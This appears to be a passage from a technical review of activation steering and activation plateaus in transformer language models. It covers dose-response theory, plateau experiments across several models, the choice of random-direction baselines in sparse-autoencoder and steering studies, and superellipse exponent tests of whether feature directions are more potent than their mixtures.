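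However, every random direction with unequal slopes steadily raises the total probability of some set of tokens. Tokens whose slope is above a chosen value always have a higher average slope than the rest, so their total probability rises from 0 at large negative doses to 1 at large positive ones. An analyst who picks the tokens after seeing which ones rise can therefore find such a curve even for a meaningless direction.

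The direction matters because it determines which tokens gain probability. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the output as roughly linear and multiplies the normalised steering direction by the matrix that produces the logits. The tokens that score highest in the result become more likely. If those tokens are unrelated to the intended concept, the effects are unpredictable.

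### The loss near zero dose

Theorem 3.8 describes the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. For small α, the loss rises by approximately

½ α² × (the variance of *M* under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts)

The loss has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. A real model is not exactly at the minimum, so a small push in some directions could lower its loss slightly.

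In the simplified model, the rise in loss equals the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered outputs. Under linear logits, this divergence grows quadratically at small doses for any direction with unequal slopes, even if training was imperfect. In the three-token example, it is 0.008 at dose 1, 0.29 at dose 5 (35 times as large), 1.4 at dose 10 and 4.7 at dose 20. On a plot tall enough to show the value at dose 20, the curve looks flat over the first few doses.

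### Saturation at large doses

With linear logits, probabilities level off because they cannot go below 0 or above 1, while the KL divergence keeps growing. Transformers have a further limit because they normalise activations before computing the logits. The common form, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number.

Proposition 4.1 shows that the logits approach those of the normalised **v** alone as the push α**v** grows. After the push, the activation at the end of the network is **h** + α**v** + **R**(α), where **R**(α) is the sum of everything the later blocks add. Each block receives a normalised input, so **R**(α) stays below a fixed size however large α becomes, and α**v** eventually outweighs **h** and **R**(α).

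This limit does not depend on **h**, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. This holds for any nonzero direction, at every token position that receives the push. LayerNorm, another form of normalisation, also subtracts the mean, so there the coordinates of **v** must not all be equal. If the push is at right angles to the rest of the activation and ten times as long, the activation is within 6° of its final direction. A random vector therefore saturates just as a steering vector does, so saturation alone does not show what a direction represents.

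Normalisation can also make a curve level off well short of 0 or 1, because it bounds the logits. With RMSNorm, reversing **v** flips the sign of every limiting logit, so isotropic random directions are equally likely to end up favouring Yes or No.

The design of a test can determine where its curve levels off. Bigelow and colleagues found that, beyond the range in which log-odds moved linearly, the probability of the persona's answer converged to 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. The persona's answer was Yes to half of their questions and No to the other half. A model that gave every question the same probability of Yes, whatever its value, would give the persona's answer an average probability of exactly 0.5, so Proposition 4.1 offers a simple explanation. Kelkar and colleagues treated a rate near 50% as one of two signs that steering had broken the model. They showed each question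 with its two answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would also score 50%.

The dose at which saturation begins depends on the length of the activations. In Mráz and Shenk's experiment, the average length was 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. Their largest push, of length 128, if made at right angles to an activation of average length, would turn it by about 32° at layer 24 and 20° at layer 48.

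*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports evidence from seven models that an activation's angle matters more than its length. Adding a vector had much the same effect whether or not the researchers then restored the activation to its original length. Simple classifiers could identify concepts from an activation's direction but did little better than chance from its length. Length still affected fluency. Under strong steering with the angle held fixed, making activations 20% longer improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. This may be because a longer activation turns less when later blocks add their outputs to it.

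### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and coding. For each vector, they used 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that expressed its opposite or came from an empty prompt.

To test Theorem 3.3, the researchers followed the eight most likely tokens at strength 200. Most of their curves had a bump, and a few rose throughout. Selecting tokens by their final probability favours curves that end high, so the tokens themselves are more informative than the shapes of their curves. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and steering towards maths favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean". When the researchers steered early layers, the favoured tokens were less related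 to the concept.

In all the models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large doses, as predicted.

The concept-probability curves matched the theory less well, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that they were S-shaped more often than not. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and hard concepts such as lying gave messier results than joy. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

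Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of this early peak. Three instruction-tuned judges produced similar S-curves, but a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

These tests used only difference-of-means vectors, so they do not measure how often random directions give the same curves.

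### The flat stretch in internal measurements

A probability curve can be flat near zero dose because the model starts out confident in another token, and a KL curve can be flat there because KL grows quadratically at first. Neither explanation applies to the Euclidean distance between perturbed and unperturbed activations at a later layer, which is measured before the softmax. If later layers only passed the perturbation along, as the residual stream does, this distance would grow in proportion to the dose from the start. Normalising the activations before measuring the distance would make the curve level off at large doses, but would not make it flat at small ones.

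An initial plateau in such a distance therefore means that the layers in between shrink small perturbations more than large ones. In Proposition 4.1, this shrinking would have to appear in **R**(α), a term that the simplified model omits and the proposition only bounds.

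## Plateaus measured inside models

Since 2024, researchers have looked for plateaus by perturbing an activation near the start of a network and measuring how far a late activation, or the output, moves. Random directions produce plateaus too. Whether the response starts flat depends mostly on the starting activation and what the network has learned, and much less on the direction of the perturbation.

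### Real and random starting points

This line of work began with a July 2024 post by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel. They ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and changed the activation at the last token position after the first layer. In one experiment, they randomly perturbed both real activations, which the model had produced from text, and random activations drawn from a normal distribution. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the output until about 40°, where the component in the random direction is 84% as long as the component along the original activation. The curves for random activations had no such flat stretch.

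KL divergence makes any curve look flat near zero, but it was the readout for both kinds of starting point, so on its own it is a poor explanation for the difference between them.

Another experiment kept a real base activation fixed and varied the direction. Pushes towards a different real activation changed the output at smaller doses than pushes towards random activations. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he was less confident in this result, because the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference. The note does not apply to the comparison of starting points.

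Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated both experiments with 1,000 pushes of each type. They mainly measured the straight-line distance between activations after the last layer, because they had found that KL divergence gave a step-like curve even when they pushed the final activation, with no layers left to create a plateau.

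The distance curves also had a steep section, which was steepest at an average push length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones, in a model whose activations are typically about 56 long. However, the curves rose in a straight line at the start, rather than staying flat, and then steepened. For pushes towards random activations, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value until a length of about 15. "Plateau" in this literature can therefore mean a gentle slope, where small pushes still have an effect in proportion to their size.

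Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial starting points with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They replaced each dictionary direction present in a real activation with another that occurs about as often. In a more careful version, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest direction and the others. They pushed each starting point towards a random activation and noted when the late distance reached 20.

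Plateaus were longest around real activations and shortest around the simpler artificial ones. The more carefully constructed artificial activations had plateaus about as long as those around random draws with the mean and covariance of real activations. Combining realistic components in realistic amounts was not enough to reproduce the full plateau.

### Paths between two prompts

Other experiments move an activation toward a second real activation instead of in a random direction. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations **A** and **B** of two prompts after the first layer. They replaced **A** with **A** + α(**B** − **A**) at 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. They divided this distance by its value at α = 1, so a response proportional to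 α would be a straight line with slope 1.

One experiment in Qwen2-0.5B compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very". The model predicts quite different next words after these two prompts. The curve stayed low, jumped, and levelled off. The final flat stretch is the plateau around the second prompt, approached from the other side, rather than the saturation that normalisation produces at large doses. A random direction generally does not end at a real activation.

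Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau. The curve was close to straight for a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" paired with the same sentence ending in "a cloud of dust", and for two other pairs of similar prompts. Janiak and colleagues conclude that such prompts share one stable region, their term for a set of activations that lead to nearly the same output. This is plausible, but the curve is weak evidence for it because dividing by the final distance removes the information about how far the output moved. A straight line could also come from two prompts with quite different outputs and no boundary between them.

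A larger sample of prompt pairs somewhat supports the shared-region interpretation. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs whose steepest slope was above 10 had different last tokens. The activations come from the last position after only one layer, so prompts with the same last token probably start with similar activations.

*Stable regions and training.* Janiak and colleagues then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In randomly initialised OLMo models, the median curve was close to a straight line. It became more step-like during training, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Among fully trained OLMo and Qwen2 models, larger ones had steeper curves.

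A median curve can become steeper because more pairs acquire a boundary or because existing boundaries become sharper. To look at this directly, the researchers mapped the outputs over flat slices, each through three real activations in OLMo-7B. Before training, the outputs changed smoothly across the slices. By 2,750 billion training tokens, the slices had separate areas of nearly constant output with narrow borders, and there are hints in some slices that areas split as training continued.

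The near-straight curves of the untrained networks suggest that the architecture alone does not create plateaus, but this control is a bit lenient. Initial weights are usually small, so the blocks of an untrained network may add little to the residual stream, which would make a near-straight curve unsurprising. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would be a stricter control because it would keep their sizes but destroy what the network had learned.

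A jump in the curve need not come from one unit crossing its cut-off. The MLP blocks in Qwen2 contain gates, which are numbers that scale the signals passing through the block. Between the two ends of a path in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, yet the output usually crossed only one boundary. This is closer to the example with many detectors than to the one with a single detector. But most of the sign changes have no visible effect on the curve, so random geometry and cut-offs don't explain where the boundary lies.

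Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the input vectors of two tokens and reported that models treated some blends as having a meaning distinct from either token. In those cases, the path between the tokens is more complicated than two plateaus and one jump.

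### Locating the plateau in GPT-2 Large

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, investigated which parts of a network create the flat stretches. They worked with GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and with prompt pairs that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They rotated the last-token activation from one prompt to the other while changing its length evenly. At each step they recorded

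*d* = ‖**x** − **A**‖ / (‖**x** − **A**‖ + ‖**x** − **B**‖)

where **x** is the resulting activation or output and **A** and **B** are its values for the two original prompts. The measure runs from 0 at the first prompt to 1 at the second. If the network simply carried a straight path through unchanged, *d* would rise in a straight line, so the formula does not create a plateau by itself.

They first recorded *d* at every layer after the intervention and found that each layer made the flat parts flatter and the boundary steeper. Intervening later while still reading out at the last layer had the opposite effect, because the perturbation passed through fewer layers. When they kept the number of intervening layers fixed and moved the whole window through the network, early layers sharpened the plateaus more, but plateaus still appeared in late layers, so no single layer is solely responsible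 for the sharp transition.

Next, they froze one type of block at a time. For each layer, they averaged the MLP output over all steps of the path and used that average at every step. The MLP blocks could then no longer respond to the change in input, and the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention blocks in the same way had a relatively small effect, although attention was a plausible cause because it contains its own softmax, which can turn a steady change into an S-curve.

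The freezing experiment shows that plateaus need MLP outputs that vary along the path. It doesn't show that the MLP blocks developed during training to protect the network from errors, since freezing them also removes most of the network's nonlinear computation. But untrained OLMo models also contain MLP blocks, and their curves are nearly straight. Together, the results suggest that plateaus depend on what the MLP blocks learn, though they come from different models. Both tests also used paths between prompts. Repeating them with isotropic random directions would show directly whether the same blocks cause the plateaus in ordinary random-direction sweeps.

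*Removing LayerNorm.* Normalisation could also bend the curves, so Shinkle and Heimersheim tested a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation. Its curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model. But the model was originally trained with LayerNorm and needed further training after the change, so other parts may have taken over LayerNorm's role. In the ordinary model, activations become shorter near the boundary. A change of a given size rotates a short activation more than a long one, and LayerNorm passes on that larger rotation, so LayerNorm may help sharpen the boundary.

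Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated the Jacobian of each MLP block at each step of the path. The Jacobian is the matrix of how quickly each output changes with each input. They summarised it by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm spiked where the output changed fastest and was lower on the plateaus.

They note that sensitivity along the path itself might be a better measure. For random directions, though, the Frobenius norm is exactly the right one. If **J** is the Jacobian and **u** a random direction of length one in *d* dimensions, then

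average of ‖**Ju**‖² = ‖**J**‖² / *d*

with the Frobenius norm on the right. A low value near a real prompt therefore means that the MLP blocks respond weakly to a typical tiny random push, not just to a push towards one other prompt.

Small differences in sensitivity can add up over many layers because they multiply. Suppose each layer shrinks small differences between activations by 5% on the plateau and stretches them by 5% at the boundary. After 35 layers, a difference on the plateau is 0.17 times its original size and one at the boundary is 5.5 times, a 33-fold contrast. (This is an invented illustration. In a real network, most points soon leave the boundary, because each layer moves them towards one prompt or the other.)

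Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many MLP units switched between positive and non-positive output at each step, relative to the distance the MLP input had moved. The count rose at the boundary in most layers. A prompt pair with a nearly straight response curve showed no such rise.

### Later confirmation

The GPT-2 results were early and exploratory, and Heimersheim co-authored all the plateau experiments described so far. Later work extends the results to more models, and one of the later studies comes from a different group.

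Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found activation plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They perturbed layer 2 and measured the distance at the second-to-last layer, taking medians over 30 five-token prompts. One model was Gemma-2-9B, so the exception Janiak and colleagues reported does not hold for every Gemma model and method.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated an activation through a full circle at constant length and measured how fast the output of one or more layers changed with the angle. Real activations sat in a basin where the output changed slowly, and the rate of change peaked roughly 90° away on either side. Some of these experiments removed all the preceding text except a start marker, which left attention almost no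 context to use. The results agree with the finding in GPT-2 Large that plateaus come mainly from MLP blocks.

The comparison with artificial activations was less clear than in GPT-2 small. Finlayson and colleagues made one set by shuffling each coordinate among real activations and another by sampling from a normal distribution matching their mean and covariance. Both sets also lay in low-speed basins, and over a single layer their speed profiles did not differ significantly from those of real activations.

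The difference showed up on circles through two activations. Two real activations had a high-speed barrier between them, while two artificial ones generally shared a basin. A randomly chosen pair from the 128 real pairs had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation.

Artificial activations with realistic statistics can therefore also respond weakly to small perturbations, at least over a few layers. Training appears to add separate basins for different inputs, and in GPT-2 small it also made the plateaus around real activations wider than those around artificial ones.

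### What a plateau shows about a direction

A steering curve that starts flat is weak evidence of a dedicated mechanism, because perturbing the same activation in a random direction would probably also have little effect at first.

Changing the base activation or undoing the training weakens or removes the plateau, while changing the direction mostly moves the dose at which it ends. An ordinary steering experiment uses a real prompt and a trained model, so it meets the conditions for a plateau whichever direction the researcher picks. An initial plateau is therefore informative about the base activation and the network, but is weak evidence of what the direction represents. The dose at which the plateau ends could still be informative, provided that the random directions are a fair comparison.

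These results do not fully apply to every steering experiment. Most plateau studies perturb one token position in an early layer, whereas steering often perturbs many positions in a middle layer. Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves in Qwen2-1.5B when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1, though a clear jump remained. A steering experiment therefore needs random-direction curves measured at the same layer and positions, and cannot rely on the 40° figure from GPT-2 small.

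### Competing explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel attributed plateaus to error correction. A reader of their post objected that plateaus would follow from good performance alone, with or without superposition. The reader argued that many slightly different inputs should lead to the same prediction, so an accurate model must respond similarly to slightly different activations. Random activations never occur in training, so nothing pushes the model to be stable around them.

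This explanation fits the evidence well. Untrained models lack plateaus, more training and larger models sharpen them, and artificial activations in GPT-2 small have weaker ones. Error correction would produce much the same pattern, so these findings don't distinguish between the two explanations. Heimersheim replied that good performance explains why a model should be stable but not how it becomes stable. In a quick test, the difference between real and random activations disappeared when the perturbation was applied at the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, which suggests that the layers in between create the difference. Heimersheim still thought that some form of error correction was necessary, but conceded that it need not be the one the superposition theory describes.

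The two accounts are partly compatible, because one is about why training would favour plateaus and the other about how the network produces them. They come apart if error correction works on each feature separately. An activation assembled from the right features in the right amounts should then have a plateau like that of a real activation. The SAE-based activations of Giglemiani and colleagues did not. SAE directions may simply not be the features that GPT-2 uses, but the result is still some evidence against the simplest feature-by-feature version. (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test the idea differently, by checking whether single directions break a plateau more easily than mixtures of them.)

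Some evidence also suggests that networks move unusual activations back towards natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues followed artificial activations through successive layers and measured how much each layer changed their length. Natural activations usually grow at each layer. The artificial ones shrank at many layers, but after more layers their growth approached the natural rate. In Llama, an activation with a completely random direction moved almost at once into the low-growth region typical of natural activations. Growth is only an indirect sign of position, so these results support a return to a more natural region but don't show that a perturbed activation regains its original meaning.

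*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) seems to offer more direct evidence of recovery. It injected a vector into the residual stream and compared each later layer with an undisturbed run. The two activations became more similar in direction, and the part of their difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially. Later layers can increase the similarity simply by adding the same large vectors in both runs. The shrinking is more convincing, although the network could have moved the difference into other directions instead of removing it.

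Recovery of this kind explains a plateau only if it removes a larger fraction of small perturbations than of large ones. If each of ten layers removes 10% of a perturbation regardless of its size, 35% of it remains, and the response is a straight line. In GPT-2 small, the distance curves slope from the start, so the network doesn't fully remove even small perturbations.

One known correction mechanism has the same limitation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect comes from training, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of pretraining and began to appear by 21%.

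When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, which would lower a response curve without giving it a flat start. The two model families without this mechanism were GPT-2 and Phi. Researchers first found plateaus in GPT-2, and Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in Phi. Cancellation between neighbouring layers is therefore not necessary for plateaus, though it could still affect their width in models such as Llama and OLMo.

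## Comparing meaningful directions with different random ones

If a steering vector for joy ends a plateau at a smaller angle than random directions do, the gap may depend on how the researcher drew the random directions. Real activations vary a lot along some axes of activation space and very little along others. Isotropic random directions don't follow this pattern, so almost any direction built from real activations could seem to have an unusual effect compared with them. Researchers ran into this problem in a 2024 dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

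### The sparse-autoencoder dispute

An SAE produces an imperfect copy of each activation. *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are Empirically Pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested how much the imperfections matter in GPT-2 small. Over 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer with their SAE copies and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. As a control, Gurnee replaced the same activations with random points that were as far from the originals as the SAE copies were. In the residual stream, the SAE copies produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

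Two simple explanations for the extra damage failed. SAE copies are shorter than the originals, but shortening an activation without changing its direction left the output almost unchanged. SAE errors at neighbouring positions might also add up in a way that independent random errors do not, but when Gurnee changed only a single token, the SAE copies still usually did more than twice as much damage as random errors. Some SAE copies did about as much damage as the average of 500 random points around the same activation, while others did far more.

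Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, but also warned that isotropic noise might be a poor baseline. In Gurnee's example, activations have 1,000 dimensions but mostly lie within 500 of them, and the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. Half of a random push's squared length then falls in those other 500. Since KL divergence grows with the square of a small push, the random push would produce half as much KL divergence as an equally long push within the first 500, which is a twofold gap. By the same reasoning, a 4.5-fold gap would require about 78% of the dimensions to have little effect.

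One reader of the post thought the large errors might be a good sign. If the network suppresses noise spread thinly over many features, a random perturbation should have little effect, while an SAE error concentrated on a few real features would exceed their cut-offs and change the output. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then always be much worse than random ones, but many were not. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a closely related prediction two years later.

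### A baseline that follows real activations

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with random directions that match the covariance of real activations. The covariance describes how much activations vary along each axis and which coordinates vary together. To make such a direction, they drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the result to the required length. They also tried the difference between two real activations other than the one they were perturbing.

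Isotropic directions gave the same large gap that Gurnee found. But covariance-matched directions changed the output much more than isotropic ones, and most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors and covariance-matched perturbations of equal length produced nearly the same KL divergence. The match was looser at other layers, where SAE errors sometimes changed the output more than covariance-matched perturbations and sometimes less. Much of the apparent defect in SAEs was therefore due to using isotropic noise as the baseline.

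*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also supports this conclusion. It reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE error vector and over 90% of its norm. Isotropic noise has no such relationship to the activation, so comparing it with SAE error is not like-for-like.

The new baseline also weakened evidence that SAEs find directions the model relies on. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along individual directions from SAE dictionaries, and those from every SAE they tested had larger effects than isotropic directions. Compared with covariance-matched directions, however, some SAEs' directions had larger effects and others had smaller ones, depending on how the SAEs were trained and how many dictionary directions they used per activation.

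*Subtracting the original activation.* The July 2024 post that first reported plateaus in GPT-2 had a different flaw. It pushed each activation along the target minus the original, so a full push removed the original activation. A push along the difference between two other activations leaves the original in place. Lee and Heimersheim compared the two designs at layer 6, where two real activations are about 82 apart on average, using pushes of length up to 101. Directions that subtracted the original had larger effects. Without the subtraction, directions built from real activations barely differed in effect from covariance-matched ones.

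They conclude that the subtraction probably influenced the earlier finding that pushes towards real activations are especially potent. This explanation is incomplete, because pushes towards artificial activations also subtract the original activation. The endpoint may matter too, since a push towards a real activation ends in another region that training has shaped, while adding the difference between two unrelated activations generally doesn't.

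All these comparisons use averages over 2 million tokens. The main ordering held on 15 million tokens, but Lee and Heimersheim note that it was less clear in individual curves.

Some SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output rather than to reproduce the activation closely. Perturbations of up to about 50 in length along these SAEs' error directions hardly changed the output, but beyond that the KL divergence rose steeply. Training had selected these errors for having little effect on the output, so a pronounced plateau followed by a sharp threshold can indicate a direction that normally has little influence on the model.

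### What each kind of direction holds fixed

Several kinds of random direction are now in use, and each one preserves a different amount of the structure of a steering vector.

| Direction | How a researcher makes it | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution | Length only |
| Covariance-matched | Subtract two draws from a normal distribution fitted to activations | The spread of activations along every axis |
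| Principal-component | Take an axis along which activations vary most, or a random mix of the top few | The most variable part of activation space |
| Random-difference | Average the differences between randomly paired real activations | The spread of activations and the averaging step |
| Sign-randomised | Take the steering vector's own prompt pairs and randomly swap the two sides of each | The prompts, the pairs and the averaging step |

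Random-difference and covariance-matched directions are more alike than their construction methods suggest. Averages of many independent vectors tend towards a normal distribution, so the average of 30 random differences is close to a covariance-matched draw. Averaging also removes most of the effect of any clustering among real activations.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show how much the choice of control can affect a verdict. They built a vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and measured how far it moved the logits towards the desired answers, averaged over 128 questions. The vector scored 4.23. They then tested 320 directions of each of three kinds. 95% of isotropic directions scored below 2.35, and 95% of random mixes of the top eight principal components scored below 3.84. None of either kind beat the vector. For sign-randomised directions the 95% mark was 4.12,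 and four scored higher than the vector. On these average scores, the vector met the researchers' preset criterion against the first two controls but not the third. It failed a second criterion, for the questions on which it worked worst, against all three controls, so it did not pass the full test.

Much of the difference comes from how closely each control resembles the steering vector. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Isotropic directions had cosines with the steering vector of around ±0.014, about 1/√*d* for a model with *d* = 5,120 dimensions. For the principal-component mixes, the cosines had a spread of 0.34. Cosines between random directions in eight dimensions and a fixed vector within those dimensions have a spread of 1/√8, or about 0.35, so the steering vector must lie almost entirely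 within the top eight components.

For the sign-randomised directions, the spread was 0.58, and a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5. Swapping the sides of a pair reverses its difference vector. If all the difference vectors pointed the same way, any mixture of swaps would give the original direction or its opposite, apart from length. Real difference vectors agree only partly, but adding more pairs does not remove the resemblance. The four directions that beat the steering vector were close to copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so their results are only weak evidence that the steering vector is not special. Beating isotropic directions is also only weak evidence that a vector is special.

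Equal length also doesn't guarantee an equal dose. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the effect of a perturbation can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. For a small push of length *c* along a direction **v** of length one,

KL divergence ≈ ½ *c*² **v**ᵀ**Fv**

where **F** is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the output probabilities change in each direction. Two pushes of the same length can therefore disturb the output by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues adjusted the length of every push until it produced a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts. Even then, isotropic directions averaged 26.5% of the steering vector's effect.

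Matching the KL divergence makes it easier to tell whether a vector changes the output in a particular way or just changes it a lot. It is less suitable for testing whether a vector ends a plateau at a smaller dose, because it removes the difference in potency the test is meant to measure.

### The plateau-breaking angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared each meaningful direction with both random directions and mixtures of meaningful ones. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and they used the same layers and prompts as in their plateau measurements.

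Their rotations keep the activation's length constant but still remove part of the original activation, about 23% at 40°. The amount removed depends only on the angle, so it is the same for every direction. This avoids the unequal subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim found in the earlier work.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median response across the prompts exceeds a level *T*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first used the same *T* for all directions, based on the response to isotropic ones. This failed because directions differed too much in sensitivity, by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the response by KL divergence. Weak directions never reached *T*, and strong ones crossed it at tiny angles.

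They then set *T* separately for each pair of directions, at half of the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that both directions are certain to reach it. However, this makes a direction's plateau-breaking angle depend on its partner, since a partner with a weak maximum response lowers *T* and makes the plateau appear to end sooner. The angles are therefore useful for comparing directions within a pair, but not for ranking all directions.

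One example used contrastive directions for wealth and gender, which are averages of the differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". At every angle, each direction produced a larger response than the median of ten isotropic directions on at least 63% of the prompts. The meaningful directions therefore had a larger effect overall, but not on every prompt. As the SAE dispute showed, such a gap could arise simply because the baseline directions are isotropic.

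### Mixtures of two directions

The central test measures the angle at which a mixture of two concept directions ends the plateau. Suppose the wealth and gender directions each end it at 40°. A push halfway between them has the same length but is only partly aligned with either. If the network responds to the overall size of the push, the mixture should also end the plateau at 40°. If the network has a separate cut-off for each concept, the mixture should need a larger angle, because neither component is large enough at 40°.

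To make the two directions comparable, the researchers first remove any overlap with the base activation and with each other. A mixing angle φ then sets the proportions, with 0° for the first direction alone, 90° for the second alone and 45° for an even mixture. Rotating an activation **a** by an angle α towards the mixture moves it by

*x* = ‖**a**‖ sin α cos φ along the first direction, and

*y* = ‖**a**‖ sin α sin φ along the second.

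Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response depends only on the sum *w*₁|*x*|ᵖ + *w*₂|*y*|ᵖ, where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the sensitivities to each direction. The plateau ends when this sum reaches a fixed value. Measuring the two pure directions, which break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, determines the weights. The plateau-breaking angle α of any mixture then satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

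This is the equation of a superellipse. With *p* = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, or a circle once each axis is divided by its own plateau-breaking value, and mixtures have no disadvantage. As *p* increases, the boundary bulges outwards at the diagonal and approaches a square, where each direction has an independent cut-off.

If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be pushed 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as far as either pure direction, measured by the sine of the angle. At *p* = 2.4, this is about 6% further, so a plateau that ends at 40° along either pure direction would end at about 43° along the mixture. With fully independent cut-offs, the mixture would need to go 41% further, to about 65°.

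This test can distinguish directions even when their response curves have the same shape. The formula gives the same boundary for any response that increases with the sum, whether it is a straight line, a logistic curve or an abrupt step. Dividing by α₁ and α₂ also removes differences in overall sensitivity, which caused the problem with isotropic baselines. The test therefore measures only whether the pure directions are more potent than their mixtures.

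The exponent matters for error correction because superposition involves more features than dimensions. With *p* = 2, the response has at most one independent sensitivity per dimension, and any mixture of two equally sensitive directions at right angles is just as sensitive. The network therefore could not distinguish a set of feature directions larger than the number of dimensions from all their mixtures. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

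### Exponents for six kinds of direction

The researchers fitted exponents for three kinds of candidate feature direction and three kinds of control. The contrastive directions covered 14 concepts (such as wealth, gender and honesty), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The SAE directions were the 33 most active entries in a published dictionary for Gemma. The MELBO directions came from searching, without labelled prompts, for perturbations that change later activations as much as possible.

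| Direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal-component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

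The last column applies the formula for equally sensitive directions to the mean exponents.

The three controls have nearly the same exponents, although they differ in how well they match real activations. Random-difference and principal-component directions follow the spread of activations, but their exponents are still near 2. Resemblance to ordinary activations therefore does not seem to explain the higher exponents of the meaningful directions, although it explained much of the SAE gap.

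The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, whose interval is well above those of all the controls. The interval for SAE directions is only just above them. The interval for MELBO directions extends down to 2.01 and overlaps with those of all three controls, so their advantage is less certain. Only the contrastive result has been replicated in other models, namely Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added vectors instead of rotating, perturbed layers 5, 10 or 20, measured KL divergence, or halved or doubled *T*. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

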